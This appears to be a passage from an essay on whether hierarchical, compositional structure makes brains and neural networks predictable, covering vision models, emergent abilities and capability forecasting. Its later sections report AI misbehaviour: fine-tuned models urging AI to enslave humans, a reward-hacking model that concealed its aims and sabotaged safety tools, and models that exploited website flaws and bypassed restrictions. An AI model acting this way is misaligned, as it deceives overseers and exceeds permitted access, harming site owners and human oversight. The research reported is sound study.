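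The model and people could reach similar scores by different methods, so the researchers also compared their answers picture by picture. The model tended to report an animal more often in pictures where more people saw one, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 depending on the animal's distance from the camera. Turning the pictures sideways or upside down also affected the model and people similarly, even though the model had no extra training on rotated pictures. These results are good evidence that features like the model's can account for quick judgements, but they do not show that adding more levels would match people better. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) suggest in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis* that people rely on features of intermediate complexity in rapid categorisation, and that deeper networks may use more complex features than people do.

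The comparison covers only about the first 150 milliseconds of vision. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, reports that people can categorise a new scene in less time than that, but says that becoming aware of it may take significantly longer and probably requires feedback. People did better than Serre's model when no noise followed the picture, though their accuracy was only about five per cent higher than with the 50-millisecond delay. The model did much worse when the animal was small and the scene cluttered. Early results suggested that it improved considerably when signals from higher levels were added to focus it on the region around the animal.

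### Signals that travel down

Every cortical area that sends signals up to another area also receives signals back from it (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, 2025). In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the returning signals are predictions. In this theory, called predictive coding, a higher area predicts the activity of a lower one, and the lower area sends up only the error. If the prediction is 8 and the actual activity is 10, the lower area sends up 2. The higher area uses the error to revise its current interpretation and, more slowly, to adjust its connections.

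Researchers have found neurons in visual and auditory areas that seem to signal predictions or prediction errors. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* compares language models with the brain activity of 304 people listening to stories, and finds that certain frontal and parietal areas predict furthest ahead. But in *How deep is the brain?*, Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) caution that only a few studies have tested whether predictions or errors pass through several levels in turn. They add that a single area could do similar calculations locally.

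Feedback makes the brain harder to predict from its parts, whatever information it carries. In Serre's model, the picture alone determines a unit's response, but in the cortex, a V1 cell's response can also depend on activity in higher areas, which depends on earlier pictures and on what the person is trying to do.

### A shallower brain

Signals can also skip levels of the hierarchy. V1 connects directly to a higher area that responds to motion, and areas at different levels can respond to a flash almost simultaneously. Serre's model includes some of these shortcuts, with routes that bypass V4 or part of IT. Suzuki and colleagues put more emphasis on connections between the cortex and the structures beneath it. Every cortical area, high or low, exchanges signals directly with such structures, including the thalamus, which also relays most sensory input to the cortex.

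According to the shallow brain hypothesis, the cortex works partly as a hierarchy and partly as one giant layer whose areas all send signals in parallel to the structures below the cortex. In the control of eye movements, for example, V1, the parietal cortex and the frontal eye field all send signals straight to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. The textbook account describes only a chain from V1 to the parietal cortex and then to the frontal eye field, which issues the command. An experiment by Tang and Higley supports the idea that low areas do more than pass signals to higher ones. They found that animals learning to blink at a visual cue needed the cells that run from V1 directly to the brainstem.

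Under the shallow brain hypothesis, composition might happen beneath the cortex. Suzuki and colleagues make a testable prediction that if a task depends on both the angle of a line and the identity of a face, the brain combines the two there, whereas a strict hierarchy would carry the angle up to the level that recognises faces. They accept that the cortical hierarchy is useful for representing abstract features. "Shallow" describes only the number of areas in a row. A short chain of areas may still do a deep computation, because imitating a single cortical neuron can take an artificial network of five to eight layers.

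Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026), in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, built a model with a cortical hierarchy and a shortcut beneath it. The model had to look towards the brighter of two squares or, after a different cue, the dimmer one. Its average reaction times were 189 milliseconds for the brighter square and 241 for the dimmer, compared with 179 and 231 in monkeys. One version relied mainly on the shortcut when the squares differed clearly in brightness and on the hierarchy when they were hard to tell apart. The match with monkeys is suggestive, but Lee and colleagues had wired the model's cortex to silence the shortcut whenever the dimmer square was the target, so some of the extra time for that square was built in. They say the hypothesis itself has not yet been proven.

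### Whole objects at every level

Jeff Hawkins described the cortex as a hierarchy in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) revised this picture, arguing that every cortical column, a patch of cortex about a millimetre across, learns complete models of objects. A column that receives signals from one fingertip can learn the shape of a cup as the finger moves over it, if the column keeps track of where the finger is on the cup. Many columns model the same cup and reach agreement through sideways connections.

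The theory's mechanism for tracking position is based on grid cells, which represent an animal's location as it moves. Each grid cell fires at many places in a repeating pattern, so a single group of them can't identify a location uniquely, but several groups whose patterns have different spacings can do so together. Ten groups that can each distinguish 20 positions could together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion.

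The column can then combine objects by storing where one sits on another. If a logo's origin is 3 centimetres across and 2 up on a cup, a point 1 across and 1 up in the logo is 4 across and 3 up on the cup. The column doesn't have to relearn either object. The logo can contain a picture of the same cup with the same logo, whereas a stack that needs a new level for each nested part eventually runs out of levels.

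Other researchers have reported grid-like cells in the human frontal cortex and in an area of the rat cortex that handles touch, but these findings fall far short of showing that every column has them. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* calls the topic "unsettled". In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) call the cortex a "heterarchy" because so many of its connections don't fit a ranking, but they keep a role for hierarchy. They propose that the connections between levels link a parent object, such as the cup, to a child object, such as the logo. The theory does drop the idea that low levels hold only fragments.

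### Monkeys that reuse parts

Recent recordings give more direct evidence of reuse than any of these theories. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to look at a coloured shape and answer by moving their eyes to one of four targets.

| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
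| Colour | Colour | Upper right or lower left |
| Mixed | Colour | Upper left or lower right |

The mixed task combines the judgement from the colour task with the eye movements from the shape task. The researchers trained a program to read the colour from the activity of prefrontal neurons during the colour task. Without retraining, the program could also read the colour during the mixed task, starting 65 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A program trained to read eye movements in the shape task also worked on the mixed task, where the eye-movement signal appeared about 63 milliseconds after the colour signal. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to use the same codes in more than one task, in the order the task requires.

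The monkeys got no cue when the task changed, so they had to infer it from their rewards. As they learned that the mixed task had replaced the shape task, the program's accuracy in reading colour rose from 64 to 69 per cent (chance is 50), and the signal for shape weakened. An internal estimate of the current task apparently strengthens some codes and weakens others, which is another example of top-down influence.

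All five recorded regions reused the code for eye movements across tasks, but the colour code carried over much less well outside the prefrontal cortex, and not at all in the striatum, a structure beneath it. The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months. The experiment shows that brains reuse parts, but Tafazoli and colleagues leave open whether reuse helps an animal learn a new task.

Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, tested new combinations of learned strokes. Two monkeys learned to trace simple shapes on a touchscreen, and each developed its own stroke for each shape. When they traced complicated figures they had never seen, over 74 per cent of each monkey's strokes matched its own repertoire, and under 21 per cent matched the other monkey's. Given a figure halfway between a U and a circle, a monkey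 drew either its U stroke or its circle stroke, not a blend.

Activity in the ventral premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, was much the same before a given stroke regardless of where on the screen the monkey was about to draw it, how large it would be, and whether it stood alone or began a larger figure. This resembles the letter example, with strokes in place of letters, because the code pools over position and size and the monkey composes figures from the strokes. The recordings show only one step of composition, however, and Tian and colleagues do not report a further level of units for whole figures.

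### Joint levels of states and actions

Serre's model recognises things but does not act. Rao and colleagues propose a hierarchy that does both. Each level has one network that predicts what will happen next and another that chooses what to do. A state at one level determines how the level below makes predictions, and an action determines how the level below chooses its own actions.

One example is a building made of two kinds of room that recur in different places. Once the upper level has identified the kind of room, the lower level can predict the result of a step to the left. Two room layouts can describe a whole building, much as a few letters can spell many words. Options in reinforcement learning, such as "go to the door", already break actions into reusable pieces, and this scheme does the same for the places where the actions happen.

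The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Recordings from mice show that upcoming movements influence nearly the whole cortex, including areas usually considered sensory. That supports putting action at every level of the hierarchy but doesn't show that the levels are connected as Rao and colleagues suggest. Working versions have handled small problems, such as finding the parts of objects and planning routes. Rao and colleagues expect that adding such a hierarchy to language models would make them safer and easier to interpret, but they report no test of this, and nothing in the design ensures that a person could understand the lists of numbers passed between levels. Part of their case was that language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, which the best models have since nearly solved.

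### The rest of the brain

The brain is therefore good evidence that an intelligent system can use learned levels, but it doesn't support a strict stack of them. Its hierarchy is only partial, and signals also travel down it, between areas at the same level, and along routes that skip levels.

The brain is poor evidence that a hierarchy of levels is sufficient for general intelligence. Rao and colleagues put the hippocampus, which stores memories of particular events, at the top of their hierarchy, so even they add a different kind of mechanism, as Goertzel did with his associative memory. Serre estimated that his model would account for no more than a tenth of the visual cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated in 2009 that 69 billion of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back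 best known for coordinating movement. The number of neurons is a crude guide to importance, but nobody can remove everything except the cortical hierarchy to test whether general intelligence survives.

Comparing species is a rough test of whether a visual hierarchy is enough for human abilities. Much of what neuroscientists know about this hierarchy comes from macaques, whose visual areas resemble ours. Macaques are also very good at recognising objects, yet they don't learn algebra or hold conversations, so a visual hierarchy like ours is not enough. The difference could come from additional levels in the human brain, since people have far more cortex beyond the visual areas. That explanation requires the additional cortex to be arranged in levels that compose and pool, and there is much less evidence for this than there is for vision.

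## Sudden and unforeseen behaviour in trained models

If knowing the parts were enough to predict the whole, this should be easiest to show in trained models, because developers can read every weight and run the model as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Average loss is the easiest thing to predict about a model, and researchers can sometimes work out from the statistics of a text how quickly more data will reduce it. It is harder to predict when a model will acquire a particular ability, and hardest to predict how it will behave in a situation that nobody has tested.

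The loss is easy to predict partly because it is an average. If a model suddenly learns long division, its loss on ordinary text barely changes, because little of that text involves long division.

### When every part has to work

Composition can make an ability appear suddenly even if its parts improve gradually. Suppose a task needs ten subskills that succeed or fail independently. If each is 80 per cent reliable, the whole task succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Raising each to 95 per cent lifts the success rate to about 60 per cent.

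*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this effect in a small diffusion model. The model drew objects based on a three-part code for shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The researchers trained it on four of the eight combinations: a starting one and three that each changed one property. The hardest of the other four was the small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties. Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each drawing, and the researchers multiplied their probabilities to get a score.

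The model learned rough shapes and sizes within four passes through the training data, but until about the tenth pass it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour. Around the 20th pass it began to use blue in new combinations one step from the training data, and around the 40th it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. The researchers had measured success by multiplying the probabilities of getting the shape, size and colour right, so the score stayed low until the model learned colour. When they added the probabilities instead, progress looked smooth.

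They also give a simple formula for the effect. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each ability at each step, the chance that it has learned all *n* of them after *t* steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05, a model needs 14 steps to have an even chance of having learned one ability, 53 steps for all of ten, and 97 for all of a hundred. Learning a hundred abilities therefore takes less than twice as long as learning ten. A model that has learned many abilities can gain a huge number of combinations at about the same time, since even 20 abilities can form 184,756 different sets of ten. The formula assumes that the model learns each ability independently and never forgets one.

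Here composition causes the sudden change, which challenges the view that orderly composition keeps behaviour predictable. But someone who had tracked shape, colour and size separately would have known that only colour was missing. The suddenness is a problem mainly for people who measure only performance on the whole task.

In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues chose the training images so that one value in the code occurred only with small blue triangles. The model linked that value to triangles and drew small triangles when the code specified circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned. The researchers caution against applying such results directly to large models. When they repeated the main experiment on photographs of faces, the order of learning only partly matched.

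### Jumps and scoring rules

Jason Wei and colleagues started the debate about sudden gains in language models with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at simple arithmetic stayed near zero over several model sizes, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the usual examples.

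In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the sudden jumps in performance come from the scoring rule. A five-digit answer with one wrong digit gets no credit if the rule requires an exact match. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of getting all five right goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced similar jumps in vision networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

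This is the same arithmetic that Okawa and colleagues used, but the two groups draw different conclusions from it. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth curve deceptive, because a red triangle is wrong when a blue one is needed, even if its shape is right. Similarly, a sum with only four correct digits is little use to someone who needs the correct total. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks gradual under a finer score.

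Schaeffer's argument is encouraging for prediction, because a forecaster could extend the smooth curve for single digits and then calculate the chance of getting a whole answer right. But this requires knowing how many parts a task has and whether they fail independently, and small errors in the forecast for each part become large errors in the forecast for the task. If a task needs ten independent subskills, a forecast of 90 per cent reliability for each gives a 35 per cent chance of completing the task, while a forecast of 95 per cent gives 60 per cent.

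A smooth score can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model has to add 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a score based on the distance between digits treats them as equally good, even though the first is wrong by 1 and the second by 10.

Some abilities still appear suddenly when they are measured with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options. Guessing evenly among four options gives a Brier score of 0.75, and a perfect answer gives 0. All three measures began to improve only after the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level.

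The paper therefore defines emergence by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This helps forecasters because loss is predictable, but they still have to find the loss at which each ability appears, and they may first learn of that threshold from a model that has already crossed it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Sheng Lu and colleagues, who doubt that the abilities are new and attribute them to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

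### Predicting when a network will start to infer

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried to use the structure of the training data to predict when a model would suddenly improve. They invented a language with a grammar and rules about which properties each thing can have, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. It had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. They trained a small transformer to write valid sentences, unscramble jumbled ones and make sentences from given words.

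The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to perfect, and it soon got much better at unscrambling. Descriptive properties, such as being tall, took longer. Accuracy on these stayed a little above 10 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give, until some 10,000 steps, then climbed faster to reach 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising the pairs in the training sentences could have given at most 20 per cent, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

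To explain the change, Lubana and colleagues picture a line between each thing and every property that the training data pair with it. If men walk, men are stoic and lawyers walk, a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". A telephone that only rings belongs to a separate cluster. When there are few lines, most clusters are small. Past a certain number, many of them join into one large cluster, and a learner that follows the paths can suddenly infer a great deal. Physicists call this kind of transition percolation. With *E* things and *K* properties, it happens at about

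number of lines ≈ √(E × K)

A class of 90 things and 1,800 properties would reach this point with about 400 known pairs out of 162,000.

The theory predicts that the training needed before inference improves sharply will grow with the square root of *K*, the number of descriptive properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as long. The researchers observed this scaling when they varied *K*. They had predicted how the timing of a new ability would change without inspecting any weights.

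The prediction failed for a narrower skill, unscrambling descriptive sentences. The training needed grew as *K* to the power of 1.5, where *K* is the number of properties, so four times as many properties took eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this. Although they had written the language and the tasks themselves, the timing of the skill's emergence surprised them.

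Knowing the levels in the data can also help predict a half-trained model's mistakes. According to *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025), diffusion models learn the rules of an artificial grammar one level at a time, and the amount of data needed for each level matches the theory. The paper predicted that models trained on too little data would make nearby parts fit together but not the whole, and confirmed this with ordinary text and photographs.

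### Forecasts for large models

Forecasts for leading models rely mostly on past performance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But on another test, where larger models had previously done worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

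In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed a way to predict when a model's performance on a task will jump. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the jump occur at a lower level of general ability. By measuring how far different amounts of extra training moved the jump, they could estimate where it would occur without any. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method gives useful warning, but only for abilities that someone has already thought of and written a test for.

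Overall progress is easier to forecast than any one ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen along a fairly straight line, by 14 points a year. The four models that set records between February and June 2026 all scored within two points of the line, but Epoch had used their scores to draw it, so models released later are a fairer test. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, while the best score was still the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set in June. That gap of two points is small, given that Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a new record at that date ran from 161.2 to 169.9. Globaia notes that Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models, which can shift scores by a few points, so these figures are approximate.

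Extending the previous trend would have given a much worse forecast. Models without long written reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year, which would put the score at about 144 in June 2026, nearly 20 points too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared, though it couldn't determine the exact form of the growth. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A trend that has held for years can therefore break when developers change their methods.

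A high score on the index is also weak evidence of how well a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The clearest surprises concern models' conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

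On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

The control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not responsible. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently, which is evidence against the idea that the training had simply removed GPT-4o's safeguards. The effect seems to depend on the assistant in the examples harming someone who trusted it.

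Before publishing this result, the team gave other researchers a list of possible findings that included the actual ones. The respondents rated the actual findings as highly surprising.

Later studies have reproduced the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data and raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Anthropic found a related effect when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also concealed its aims, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly did not behave badly elsewhere,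 which resembles the result with the security class.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared the activity of the model's features before and after fine-tuning. A few features accounted for much of the change. The most important one normally responds to the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made them less common. In one case, further training on about 120 good examples undid the misalignment.

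These experiments give good evidence that the few features are a cause, but the features are not the whole explanation. In the Llama study, the researchers pushed the model's activity towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the original model. At best this cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7 to 20.8 per cent, even though the model's score on a test of honesty rose above that of the original.

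Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made some progress in predicting such effects from a model's internals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they recorded a model's activity as it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that this activity could predict how well aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. This is close to the evidence needed for the claim about predictability, because it forecasts a model's later behaviour from its internals. But the work came after Betley's discovery, when researchers already knew what to look for, and predicting which questions an effect will reach is easier than predicting that there will be an effect at all.

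### Unintended actions on real websites

Models also behave unexpectedly in ordinary use and testing. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on the websites of outside organisations, including government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions to reach public data. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

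Anthropic has better access to these models than anyone outside the company and still did not prevent the actions. But a list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen, since it leaves out the tasks that went as intended. It also doesn't show that the actions came from a strange interaction among the models' parts. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks might be expected to look for ways around obstacles. Someone could predict that general tendency without knowing which website or restriction it would involve.

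### Would a more orderly hierarchy have helped?

Emergent misalignment looks much like what Loosemore warned about. A small local change altered behaviour across the whole system, and experts who knew exactly how training works did not foresee it. They learned about it by experiment, as he recommended.

The explanation fits his argument less well. He expected the link between a local mechanism and its global effect to be hopelessly obscure, but within months researchers traced much of this effect to a few features and found simple ways to reduce it. They can now deliberately produce what was a surprise in early 2025, as in the Llama study. The case therefore supports his claim that people will fail to predict such effects, but not that there is "no relationship at all" to find.

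A more orderly hierarchy might not have prevented the problem, and might even have made it worse. If a model had stored a separate rule of conduct for each subject, training on insecure code could have changed only its coding. The effect probably spread because one feature affected many kinds of answer. Advocates of hierarchy want this kind of reuse, but it also lets a harmful change spread. Simon's nearly decomposable systems avoid this by keeping the links between subsystems weak, whereas a heavily shared feature is a strong link.

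Order could still help people notice such a change. If developers had a reliable list of a model's features and knew which behaviours each one affected, they could check, before training on new examples, which features those examples would strengthen. Closure would matter because the list would give false reassurance if details outside it also affected the model's behaviour.

None of these studies compares an orderly hierarchy with an ordinary network, so they can't show which is more prone to surprises. A suitable experiment would train two equally capable models, one with clearly separated, readable levels and one without. Researchers would fine-tune both on the same insecure code and measure how far any resulting misalignment spread. They would also ask people to forecast the results, giving some access to the models' features and others only a record of past behaviour. If access to the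 features improved forecasts more for the orderly model, that would support the claim about predictability, even if misalignment spread as far in that model as in the other.
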